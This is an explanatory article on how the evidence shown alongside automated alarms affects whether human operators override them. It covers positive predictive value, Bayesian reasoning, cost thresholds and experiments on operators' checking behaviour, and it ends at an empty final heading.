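# How the Evidence Shown with an Automated Alarm Affects Whether Operators Override It

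## Alarms, overrides and displayed evidence

An automated alarm is a machine's signal that a fault or hazard is present or about to appear. In many workplaces, a person decides how to respond to the alarm, often with evidence to look at, such as a sensor trace, a photograph, a box on a scan or a sentence of explanation. Suppose an ultrasonic detector on a factory line flags a metal part as cracked. The alarm comes with a photograph in which the part's surface looks intact, so the operator clears the part. But the part does have a crack, which is below the surface where the camera can't detect it.

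The operator here looked at the evidence, drew the obvious conclusion and overrode the alarm. An override is a decision to dismiss an alarm or act against it. The alarm was correct, meaning that the fault was present, whether or not anyone could see it. The photograph is an example of displayed evidence, which is anything shown with an alarm that bears on whether the alarm is correct. ("Alert" and "warning" mean the same as "alarm".) Always trusting the detector would still be a poor rule, because when faults are rare, many alarms can be false.

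### How often an alarm is correct

When a detector with a yes-or-no output checks a part, an alarm is a hit if the part is cracked and a false alarm if it is sound. Silence is a miss if the part is cracked and a correct rejection if it is sound. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define the hit rate as the proportion of real faults that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate as the proportion of fault-free cases that do. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the proportion of alarms that are false can therefore be far higher than 5%.

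What the operator needs to know is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of alarms that are correct:

PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alarm, which is the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the detector and on the base rate, which is how often the fault occurs among all the cases monitored. For example, a detector might catch 99% of cracked parts and falsely flag 5% of sound ones, on a line where one part in 1,000 is cracked. Out of 100,000 parts, 100 are cracked, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound parts. The operator sees 5,094 alarms, of which 99 are correct, so the PPV is about 2%.

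The general formula is PPV = hb ÷ (hb + f(1 − b)), where h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate. Raising the hit rate to 100% on this line would add only one correct alarm and leave the PPV at about 2%. To reach a PPV of 50%, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to roughly 0.1%.

In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2015) describes a milder case, an imaginary air cargo scanner that catches 90% of threats and falsely flags 5% of harmless items. With threats in 1% of the cargo, the scanner produces 90 correct alarms and 500 false ones, a PPV of 0.15. Cazares treats this as a clash of viewpoints. Developers judge a system by its hit and false-alarm rates, which look excellent here, while operators experience its PPV. The absence of an alarm is very informative, since 9,500 of the 9,510 items that pass without one are harmless.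 This proportion is the negative predictive value (NPV).

Low PPVs are normal wherever faults are rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that they occur even with very sensitive detectors set to very strict thresholds. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, make the same point about cars, since few moments on the road precede a collision. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most safety systems follow a fail-safe approach, which lowers PPV further because designers set the threshold very low to miss few critical events and accept more false alarms.

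Overriding an alarm is therefore often right. At a PPV of 2%, an operator who has no other evidence and dismisses every alarm is right 98 times in 100. Whether this is a sensible policy depends on how serious each kind of error is. Accepting every alarm on the factory line means about 50 needless inspections for each crack caught, which is worthwhile if the part goes into an aircraft engine but probably wasteful if it goes into a garden chair.

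An operator who reasoned purely from PPV and the consequences of each response would follow every alarm if the PPV was above some cutoff, and none if it was below. Manzey and colleagues call this extreme responding, but note that people often use probability matching instead. When told that 80% of alarms are correct, they follow about 80% of them. If they choose which alarms to follow at random, they decide correctly 68% of the time, compared with 80% if they followed every alarm. In earlier experiments by Bliss and colleagues, most participants used probability matching, and only about a tenth responded to all alarms or to none. Probability matching can be a form of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms.

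### Compliance and reliance

An operator can trust an alarm when it sounds but distrust its silence, or the reverse. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, introduced the terms researchers still use for these two responses. Compliance means doing what the alarm indicates when it sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. Overriding an alarm is a failure to comply, though it may well be justified.

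In theory, compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the NPV, because a false alarm is not evidence about whether silence is safe. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each image. Changing the NPV from .75 to .95 made no detectable difference to compliance. Contrary to the theory, reliance changed with the PPV. At a PPV of .75, participants showed no reliance on the green cue, even though it was correct 90% of the time; at a PPV of .95, they did rely on it. With only 15 people in each condition, the lack of a detectable effect on compliance is weaker evidence than the clear effect on reliance.

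Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students steer a cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. One group had an aid that never missed a failure but gave 32 false alarms alongside 40 correct ones. Because silence from this aid always meant there was no failure, these students could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet even during the silent periods they steered worse than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that the false alarms led them to keep glancing at the gauge.

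### Errors that resemble an override

People easily confuse overriding a correct alarm with two other failures, automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is following an automated output without properly weighing the other information available. It can produce errors of omission, where the operator does nothing because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, where the operator acts on a false alarm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, traces both complacency and bias to where people direct their attention, and finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for it.

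The operator who cleared the cracked part checked the alarm against other information and gave that information too much weight, which is a different error from automation bias. Advice to "look more carefully before accepting the alarm" is reasonable against automation bias, but it is useless or even harmful when the fault is a crack under the surface that the photograph cannot show.

In practice, operators sometimes decide how to respond to an alarm before they have looked at much evidence. Stanton's *Alarm initiated activities* describes how control desk engineers in industrial plants acknowledge an alarm and quickly decide whether to ignore it, monitor it, deal with it superficially or investigate it. Even when they suspect that an alarm needs investigation, they may first try to correct and cancel it "just to see what happens".

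### What the operator may see

Some alarms come with no evidence. Manzey and colleagues give the examples of a remote smoke detector and an icing alert in a cockpit. The operator must decide using only the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), or a rough sense of it, and the consequences of being wrong.

Other systems give access to raw data, such as the photograph of the metal part or the readings from a sensor. Researchers call such data "alarm validity information". The operator can then perform a raw-data check, using the data to test the alarm before responding. This adds a third option besides following or dismissing the alarm, but checking takes time away from other work.

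A display may also show the rule that triggers the alarm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a cockpit traffic display with a ring marking three miles from their own aircraft. A conflict meant another aircraft passing inside that distance. Similarly, the gauge in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues had a target value and a permitted range beside it, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, so participants could work out for themselves whether the reading was a failure. Participants in the group with many false alarms agreed with 93% of the correct alarms and 35% of the false ones. Researchers call agreement between a display and the alarm's rule consonance, and disagreement dissonance.

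A location mark is a box, outline or heatmap that shows where in an image the system detected a fault. Airport scanners draw red frames around areas of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. A mark can be in the wrong place. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, use "miscue" for a frame around something harmless when the bag has a gun or knife elsewhere. "Correct" therefore has to be defined against a fixed reference, because a miscue is a false explosives alarm on a bag that should still be stopped.

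An alarm may also show how likely a fault is, either as a percentage or as one of several levels. The version with levels is called a likelihood alarm. In one version of the traffic display, the border turned red for a predicted conflict and amber for a borderline case. Finally, a system may give a written reason, such as "echo from 4 mm below the surface, consistent with a crack".

These kinds of evidence often appear together, but some are more independent of the alarm than others. A displayed likelihood of 90% usually comes from the same calculation that set off the alarm, so an error in that calculation can make both wrong. A photograph from a separate camera can contradict the detector and so help operators catch false alarms, but it may also fail to show faults that the detector finds. Evidence sensitivity is the share of real faults that the displayed evidence shows. It is a property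 of the display, so a detector with a hit rate of 99% can easily be paired with photographs that show very few of the faults it catches.

### Four situations

An alarm is either correct or false, and the evidence shown with it either indicates a fault or does not. Each of the four combinations has its own right decision and typical mistake.

| | Evidence shows a fault | Evidence does not show a fault |
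|---|---|---|
| **Alarm correct** | Right decision: act. Typical error: a slow response, or none, after many false alarms. | Right decision: act, or order a test that can find the fault. Typical error: overriding because everything looks normal. |
| **Alarm false** | Right decision: override, after a closer look at what resembles a fault. Typical error: acting on a harmless look-alike. | Right decision: override. Typical error: acting anyway because the system raised an alarm. |

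The cracked part belongs in the top right cell, and airport security has a similar real case. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, studied screeners who inspected X-ray images of cabin bags using simulated explosives detectors. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre that ran the study, summarises the results. Trained screeners recognise a complete bomb by its battery, trigger, detonator and wires. A bare explosive has none of these and often looks like harmless organic material. Screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives when the detector caught 86% of explosives and falsely flagged 20% of harmless bags.

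CASRA reads this as a strong cry-wolf effect, the product of a PPV of only .3. That is probably part of it, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because screeners complied more often when the same detector flagged a complete bomb. The overall PPV was the same for both. What differed was what they could see in the image, and how confident they felt in judging it. (Some of those bombs they would have found without any alarm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evidence.)

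The screeners' judgement also helped, because they cleared most of the false alarms. Their final false-alarm rate was similar to their rate with detectors that falsely flagged only 5% of bags. They followed correct alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random.

A compliance rate on its own can mislead. Screeners followed 48% of alarms when the PPV was .5, and about 30% when it was .3. Random probability matching would produce similar figures, but so would perfect judgement, because an operator who accepted every correct alarm and no false ones would have a compliance rate equal to the PPV. Distinguishing the two requires separate counts for correct and false alarms. In this study, the screeners' performance fell between random matching and perfect judgement.

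According to CASRA, only 1 to 2% of images at working checkpoints contain explosives, including the simulated ones used for testing. At that base rate, the 86% detector would have a PPV of roughly 4 to 8%, well below the 30% in the experiment.

An operator can tell which column of the table applies, but not which row. An intact surface looks the same whether or not there is a crack underneath, so an operator who habitually overrides the alarm when the surface looks intact will dismiss correct alarms along with false ones. How well this habit works depends on the PPV, how serious each kind of mistake is, and evidence sensitivity. A photograph that shows no crack is a strong reason to doubt the alarm if such photographs reveal nine cracks in ten, but hardly any reason if they reveal only one in ten.

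## How an operator should weigh evidence that does not show the fault

How far a clean photograph should lower an operator's confidence in an alarm depends on two rates: how often the photograph looks clean when the part is cracked, and how often it looks clean when the alarm is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines these rates with the PPV. Let s be the evidence sensitivity, and let g be the share of false alarms in which the evidence seems to show a fault anyway, perhaps because a scratch resembles a crack. If the evidence shows nothing, then:

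P(fault) = PPV(1 − s) ÷ [PPV(1 − s) + (1 − PPV)(1 − g)]

The calculation starts from the PPV rather than the base rate because the alarm has already changed the probability of a fault. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also replaces the base rate with the PPV for anyone who works with a yes-or-no alarm.

Suppose engineers have improved the detector on the factory line until half of its alarms are correct. The photographs show 60% of real cracks, and in 10% of false alarms they show something that looks like a crack. Over 1,000 alarms, the counts are:

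| | Photograph seems to show a crack | Photograph shows nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct alarms** | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| **False alarms** | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| **All alarms** | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Of the 650 alarms with no visible crack, 200 are correct, so the probability of a crack is 200 ÷ 650, or 0.31. That is below 0.5, but almost a third of these clean-looking parts are still cracked.

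An overconfident operator on the same line might believe that the photographs show 95% of cracks. If that were true, only 25 of the 500 correct alarms would come with a clean photograph, along with the same 450 false alarms, and the probability of a crack would be 25 ÷ 475, or 0.05. The arithmetic is correct, but the operator has overestimated how many cracks the camera shows, and nothing in the photograph reveals that mistake.

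*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule in a form that is easier to use. The odds of a fault after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the fault is present divided by its probability if the fault is absent. For a clean photograph, this ratio is (1 − s) ÷ (1 − g), which is 0.44 if the camera shows 60% of cracks and 0.06 if it shows 95%. A clean photograph would be worthless as evidence if the ratio were 1 and would rule out a crack if it were 0.

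### When to act

A probability of 0.31 does not settle what to do, because a missed crack and a needless inspection have different costs. If p is the probability of a fault, overriding has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a needless response. Responding is cheaper when

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

Nixon and colleagues credit this threshold to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. It depends on how much more harm each wrong choice does than the right one. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, an undetected disease does 95 units of harm and a treated one does 15, so a miss adds 80. A needless intervention adds 5, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

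If a missed crack costs ten times as much as a needless inspection, the operator should inspect when the probability of a crack is above 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09. The operator who knows that the camera shows 60% of cracks puts the probability at 0.31 and inspects. The overconfident operator puts it at 0.05 and overrides the alarm. If a needless inspection costs one unit, inspecting all 650 clean-looking parts costs 450 units, because 450 of them are sound. Overriding all 650 alarms costs 2,000 units, because the other 200 parts are cracked.

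The harms of a miss and a needless action are often hard to put into numbers, so Nixon and colleagues instead ask how many times worse a miss would have to be to justify acting. This break-even ratio is (1 − p) ÷ p. They give the example of a woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her is at least 16 times worse than treating her needlessly. On the factory line, the break-even ratio is 2.25 for the well-informed operator and 18 for the overconfident one. Their disagreement about the camera therefore affects the decision only when the actual ratio is between 2.25 and 18. Below that range neither would inspect, and above it both would.

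A low PPV can also make a clean photograph irrelevant to the decision to inspect. The original detector's PPV was about 2%, so before anyone looked at a photograph, the probability of a crack was already below the 9% needed to justify an inspection. A clean photograph would lower it to about 0.9%. Only a photograph that seemed to show a crack could justify an inspection, by raising the probability to about 11%.

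Operators can sometimes order another test instead of choosing between acting and overriding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for doctors with this option, who should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the upper one, and test in between. Suppose a repeat scan is always right and costs a fifth as much as a needless inspection. If a miss still costs ten times as much as an inspection, the scan is the best choice whenever the probability of a fault is between 0.02 and 0.8. Both operators would order it, so a cheap and decisive test protects against a wrong belief about the camera.

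### Why a real fault may not appear

Evidence sensitivity is an average over many faults, and a particular fault may be much easier or harder to see. An operator who knows what set off the alarm can often make a better estimate than the average by asking why a real fault would not appear on the display.

Sometimes the alarm comes from a different kind of sensor than the one that produced the evidence shown to the operator. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, used microphones on a stationary car to detect vehicles approaching blind junctions, where a building hid them from any camera. The system gave its warning an average of 1.7 seconds before the vehicle came into view. During that time the camera would show an empty road whether or not a vehicle was coming, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the empty image is not evidence either way. An empty image is strong evidence against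 a vehicle that should be in plain view, but it becomes weaker as poor visibility raises the camera's miss rate. Similarly, if the ultrasonic echo comes from 4 mm below the surface, a clean photograph of the surface should leave the probability of a crack at 0.5.

An intermittent fault, such as a loose connector, may be absent when the operator checks. If the fault appears a tenth of the time, a loose connector will still give a normal reading 90% of the time, so one normal reading is very weak evidence against the fault. Twenty normal readings are much stronger evidence, because a loose connector would produce all twenty only 12% of the time. The readings have to be far enough apart to be independent, because twenty taken within one second may be no more informative than one.

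The display may also show the wrong place or the wrong moment. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, studied 46 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. An AI system put its main mark on the true site of 16 of them. Each breast was imaged in two standard views, one from above and one at an angle, and in 10 of the 16 cases the mark was correct in only one view. A radiologist with only the view from above would have had no correct mark for 7 of the 16 cancers. A view that shows no fault is evidence only against faults that would be visible from that angle. Similarly, a pressure trace that starts a second after a brief spike will look normal however large the spike was.

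When the camera's resolution is too low, a clean image is evidence against large faults but gives little information about small ones. It may still justify an override, because ruling out large faults can change how serious a miss would be. If missing a crack too fine for the camera is only twice as bad as a needless inspection, the threshold for inspecting rises from 0.09 to 0.33, and a fault probability of 0.31 falls just below it.

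Other alarms combine many weak signals, none of which looks abnormal on its own. Suppose five independent readings from a motor are each twice as likely with a failing bearing as with a healthy one. Together they multiply the odds of failure by 32, even though each is within its normal range. The alarm is already based on those readings, so an operator who checks them one by one learns nothing new. A lack of clearly abnormal readings is evidence against a fault only if failing bearings usually produce one.

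Finally, the alarm may predict a fault that has not yet developed. In 19 of their 46 cases, Moshina and colleagues found no sign at the cancer site that called for further tests, even though they knew where the cancer was. Doctors diagnosed 17 of those 19 cancers more than a year after the screening. This is consistent with tumours that had not yet grown, though some may have been present but invisible. If an alarm predicts a fault next year, a normal image today is poor evidence against it, but an image that is still normal after the predicted date is strong evidence. Waiting therefore has some value. Wickens and Colcombe point out that cockpit alerts are less certain when they predict further ahead, and that a pilot who delays a response gets more reliable information. However, the delay also leaves the pilot less time to turn.

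### The operator and the alarm as two detectors

Real evidence comes in degrees, such as a faint line that might be a crack, whereas the evidence considered so far either showed a fault or showed nothing. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models this with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well a detector separates real events from noise. It treats the operator and the alarm as two detectors monitoring noisy, partly correlated channels. Each detector receives a reading that tends to be higher when there is a fault. Its sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average reading with a fault and the average without one, measured in standard deviations.

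The alarm sounds when its reading passes a fixed cutoff. The operator then judges a separate reading, such as how crack-like the photograph looks, and should accept weaker evidence of a fault after an alarm than during silence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the best cutoff after an alarm. The operator should respond when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is above

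(C_FA ÷ C_miss) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

This is the earlier threshold in another form. With a PPV of 0.5 and a miss ten times as harmful as a needless response, the cutoff is 0.1. The clean photograph's true ratio is 0.44, so the operator should act, but the overconfident operator, who puts it at 0.06, would not.

Meyer and Kuchar also use the model to calculate how well an alarm and an operator can perform together. If each has a sensitivity (d′) of 1, their best joint d′ is about 1.3. When half of all cases are faults and both kinds of error are equally bad, this raises the share of correct decisions from about 69% to 74%. If the alarm has a d′ of 2 and the operator a d′ of 1, the best joint d′ is 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. A good approximation for the best joint d′ is √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 d′_H d′_A), where H is the human and A the alarm.

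These are upper limits, and people usually fall short of them. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people generally shifted their cutoffs too little in response to accurate aids and gave some weight to useless ones. An operator who gives a good alarm too little weight will override it because of worse evidence. The operator and alarm together can then do worse than the alarm would alone.

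Designers can make this worse by tuning the alarm without considering the operator. Sorkin and Woods found that the cutoff that best balances hits and false alarms for the alarm alone is not the best one for the operator and alarm together, and that the best cutoff for the two depends on the operator's workload. Wickens and Colcombe summarise the analysis as showing that the operator and alarm together may outperform the operator alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

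### When the alarm and the evidence share a source

Meyer and Kuchar's figure of 1.3 assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the alarm's. Their errors are often correlated because both work from the same sensor. The resulting loss of sensitivity is easiest to calculate for two equally sensitive detectors that pool their full readings. If each has a sensitivity of d′, their joint sensitivity is d′ × √(2 ÷ (1 + r)), where r is the correlation between their noise. When d′ is 1, the joint sensitivity is 1.41 if r is 0 and 1.15 if r is 0.5. If r is 1, it stays at 1 because the second reading repeats the first.

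Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, studied people who monitored a system alongside an automated alarm while doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm had independent, partly independent or dependent information. The joint sensitivity of the person and the alarm fell as the dependence increased. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and Elrif thought were closer to real life.

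Dependence also changes how much a clean display should lower an operator's estimate that there is a fault. The Bayesian calculation needs the share of *correctly flagged* faults that the evidence shows, which equals the share for all faults only if the alarm and the evidence are independent. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for both shares. Three radiologists re-examined screening mammograms from 119 interval cancers without AI help and found something that called for further tests in 37 (31%). An AI system scored 30 of the 119 at 50 or more out of 100, and the radiologists had found something in 19 of those 30 (63%). The cancers that the AI flagged were thus about twice as likely to be visible as interval cancers in general, so a clean-looking image after a flag is stronger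 evidence against cancer than the overall 31% would suggest.

The AI flagged 51% of the visible cancers but only 13.4% of those in which the radiologists found nothing. According to its manufacturer's reference data, it also gives a score of 50 or more to 13.4% of women without cancer. A flag that is equally common with and without cancer is not evidence of cancer, so the AI may have flagged some or all of the 11 cancers that radiologists could not see by chance. Subelack and colleagues read those 11 as a sign that AI can complement human readers, but they could not check whether it had marked the right spot. Moshina and colleagues could check, and their AI had marked the right spot in only one of the 7 cancers that it flagged and radiologists could not see. Still, an AI that reads the same image as radiologists can sometimes detect what they cannot see. Moshina and colleagues cite an earlier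 study of ordinary mammograms in which 37 of 120 high-scoring interval cancers were both invisible to radiologists and correctly marked.

Shared sensors cause a different problem when the alarm is false, because the noise that set it off may also appear on the display. Suppose an operator checks an alarm against the trace from the sensor that triggered it, and the trace seems to show a fault in 95% of correct alarms but also in 80% of false ones. With a PPV of 0.5, a trace that seems to confirm the alarm raises the probability of a real fault only to 0.54. Separate sensors reduce this problem but don't always remove it. Xu and Sankar note that heavy rain can dirty a camera lens and drown out a microphone at the same time.

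People seem to overlook the overlap between an automated system's evidence and their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's estimate of how likely each disease was. Judged against a panel of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy. In the model that best fitted their answers, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, where a correct calculation would give each a weight of 1. They also treated the two as independent, though both came from the same X-ray. A shadow that worries the radiologist may also have raised the AI's estimate, and counting it twice can push a judgement too far or in the wrong direction. Giving the radiologists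 the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve their accuracy.

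## What operators do when they can check the raw data

Operators first decide whether to look at the raw data, such as a photograph or a sensor trace. *The complexity of signal detection* (Allendoerfer, Pai and Friedman-Berg, 2008) describes air traffic controllers who respond to an alert but delay acting until they have more information. Manzey and colleagues draw on this work to divide the decision into two stages. If the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) seems high enough to follow it or low enough to ignore it, the operator does so without checking the data. Otherwise, the operator checks the data and then decides.

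Early experiments showed that access to the data makes people more selective. In *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity*, Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996) had 100 students respond to alarms during a tracking task. Students who received information about each alarm's validity responded to fewer alarms than the others, but more appropriately. Students who knew beforehand how reliable the alarm system was responded to more alarms.

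In a 2003 review, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, Bliss pooled seven of his own experiments. When participants could check alarms, at most 12% of them followed nearly all alarms or ignored nearly all. When they could not, up to 52% did. The alarms had PPVs between 0.5 and 0.75, much higher than those of most real alarms. Bustamante tested an alarm with a PPV of only 0.18 and found that validity information helped people tell correct alarms from false ones. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found a similar benefit from likelihood alarms, especially when people were busy.

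### The simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues covered a wider range in four experiments with 256 students. Each participant ran a simulated chemical plant. Containers of the finished chemical arrived about six times a minute, and an automated system showed a green light for acceptable quality or a red light for unacceptable quality. The participant had five seconds to let the container pass or send it for rework. Meanwhile, they had to keep the plant supplied by subtracting one number from another and ordering the difference, with 15 seconds for each order.

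Every participant's alarm was a mediocre detector, with a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 40% and a sensitivity (d′) of 1.09. The researchers produced PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 by changing only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%. Participants learned how good their alarm was over 100 practice containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw a table of its hits, misses and false alarms. A correct decision earned two points, and a miss or a needless rework lost two. Each correct order earned 1.5 points, and points were converted into money.

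The experiments differed in whether participants could check an alarm and, if so, how hard it was to check. The table shows the most common response to alarms in each experiment.

| PPV | No check | 8-second check | 14-second check | Check, with a third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| **0.3** | Ignore all, or follow some | Check | Check | Check |
| **0.5** | Follow some | Check | Check | Check |
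| **0.7** | Follow | Check | Check | Follow |
| **0.9** | Follow | Follow | Follow | Follow |

When participants couldn't check the raw data, 16 of the 35 whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less ignored at least 90% of alarms. This was reasonable because, with equal penalties for both errors, ignoring every alarm earns the most points at a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.5, it makes no difference to accuracy but leaves more time for orders. Participants in these three groups did send more orders than those whose alarms had higher PPVs.

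Another 16 of the 35 followed some alarms and ignored others. On average they followed 20% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, 47% at 0.3 and 66% at 0.5, somewhat more than probability matching would predict. The remaining three followed every alarm, including one for whom nine alarms in ten were false. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the 16 were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm sounded.

### What an eight-second check changed

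In the next experiment, 80 participants could click a "check" button and choose the container from a list. After two seconds, they saw a coloured image of the heat inside it, which always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds in total, and participants could not work on orders during that time.

People checked most alarms at every PPV up to 0.7. Manzey and colleagues had expected them to check mainly when the PPV was near 0.5 and the alarm left them most uncertain. None of the 32 people in the two groups with the lowest PPVs ignored 90% of alarms, and only two ignored more than half. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, even though the alarms were as poor as before.

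People made worse decisions when alarms were more reliable, because they trusted those alarms enough to skip checking the raw data. They decided correctly on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but on only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9.

All this checking took time away from the orders. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, people sent an average of 60.5 orders, compared with 74.7 when no check was available. A rough estimate from the payoffs suggests that checking was still worthwhile. People lost about 21 points in each block of 100 containers by sending 14 fewer orders. At a PPV of 0.3, a block contained about 47 alarms, and a person who ignored them all would have been right about 70% of the time. Being right 95% of the time meant about 12 more correct decisions. Each of these turned a loss of two points into a gain of two, so checking gained about 48 points, more than twice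 what was lost on orders.

At a PPV of 0.1, the same calculation gives only about three more correct decisions, worth 12 points, which is fewer than the lost orders would have earned. This estimate is rough because it compares different people and averages the lost orders over three groups. Manzey and colleagues call this behaviour "over-checking", but it was excessive only because the experiment penalised both errors equally. In those three decisions, operators caught faults that a person who ignored the alarms would have missed, and in a real chemical plant catching them could be worth far more than 14 orders.

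### More effort and more work

Manzey and colleagues made checking harder for 60 new participants, who had to inspect both the temperature and the pressure of a container to check an alarm. This took about 14 seconds. People checked slightly less often overall, but the pattern across PPVs stayed the same. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

A heavier workload made more difference. Another 60 participants had a third task, replacing the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. At a PPV of 0.1, people ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 0.7, people followed most alarms without checking. People still checked most often at PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5, where checking was most useful.

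Overall accuracy does not show how many faults operators missed. The group with a PPV of 0.1 again made correct decisions on alarms most often, but a person in that group who ignored every alarm would be right 90% of the time and catch no faults.

In his University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that people may also learn to ignore alarms when a valid check is available. He had 125 students act as drone operators for 100 ten-second trials. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated aid announced whether a person posing a threat was present in four photographs. The photographs always showed whether the aid was right, but they were on a separate display, so students had to stop watching the circle to look at them. Nobody told the students how reliable the aid was, so they had to learn this from feedback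 after each trial.

In the group with a PPV of 0.18, students ignored 8% of alarms without checking in the first 25 trials and 36% in the last 25. The share they followed without checking fell from 26% to 6%, while the share they checked fell only from 66% to 59%. Their accuracy on alarms rose from 73% to 86%. In the group with the highest PPV, 0.67, students ignored about 2% of alarms throughout and came to follow more of them without checking. Their accuracy fell from 83% to 78%, but their tracking improved.

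Operators checked less when checking meant a quick look at some photographs than when it meant a 14-second procedure. One likely reason is the other task they had to do. An order in the chemical plant could wait 15 seconds, long enough to complete a check, but with a drifting circle, operators start losing points as soon as they look away. If so, operators' willingness to check depends less on how long the check takes than on what goes wrong in the other task meanwhile.

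### When a check is worth its cost

Schuler gives a rule, which he credits to his adviser Jessie Yang, for when an operator should check an alarm. Suppose that a check always gives the right answer and costs C_check. Checking is better than ignoring the alarm if PPV × C_miss is greater than C_check, because a check prevents the misses. It is better than following the alarm if (1 − PPV) × C_FA is greater than C_check, because a check prevents the needless responses. The operator should therefore check when

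C_check ÷ C_miss < PPV < 1 − C_check ÷ C_FA

The same reasoning made a repeat scan of a metal part worthwhile at probabilities between 0.02 and 0.8. In the drone experiment, a correct decision earned up to five points, and Schuler estimated that each check lost 3.97 points in tracking. Checking was therefore never worthwhile, because the PPV would have had to be both above 0.79 and below 0.21. The best policy was to ignore every alarm if the PPV was below 0.5 and follow every alarm if it was above. Students moved towards this policy but were still far from it at the end. The 3.97 estimate comes from comparing trials in which students chose to check with trials in which they didn't, so it may be too high if weaker trackers checked more often.

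The rule also shows why behaviour in the chemical plant was strange. When both errors are equally serious, the range of PPVs in which checking is worthwhile is symmetrical around 0.5. Someone who should check at a PPV of 0.1 should also check at 0.9, because an unchecked decision carries a 10% risk of error in both cases. Yet participants checked nearly all the alarms that were probably false and accepted most of those that were probably true. With the third task, they still checked significantly more at 0.3 than at 0.7.

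People would behave this way if they thought a miss was worse than a needless rework, regardless of the actual payoffs. Raising C_miss lowers the bottom of the range without changing the top, so it makes unlikely alarms worth checking but not likely ones. Manzey and colleagues think the chemical plant scenario may have encouraged this behavior. They also suggest that people may have a more general bias and forgive themselves more easily for an error made by following a system than for one made by ignoring it. Responding to an alarm in the experiment took little more than a click. Real operators have to do more work to respond, so they might check likely alarms more often.

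Responses to the green light fit the first explanation. When 98% of green lights were correct, people with the eight-second check almost never checked one. When 93% were correct, they checked about 40%. With the third task, they checked only about 9%. A few misses thus led people to check much more often if they had time.

In a meta-analysis in his dissertation, Schuler estimated that people tend to follow alarms without checking them when the PPV is above about 0.7, and to check them when it is lower. He combined 22 publications on people doing two or more tasks at once, but only three reported how often people checked alarms, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

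### If the check had missed some faults

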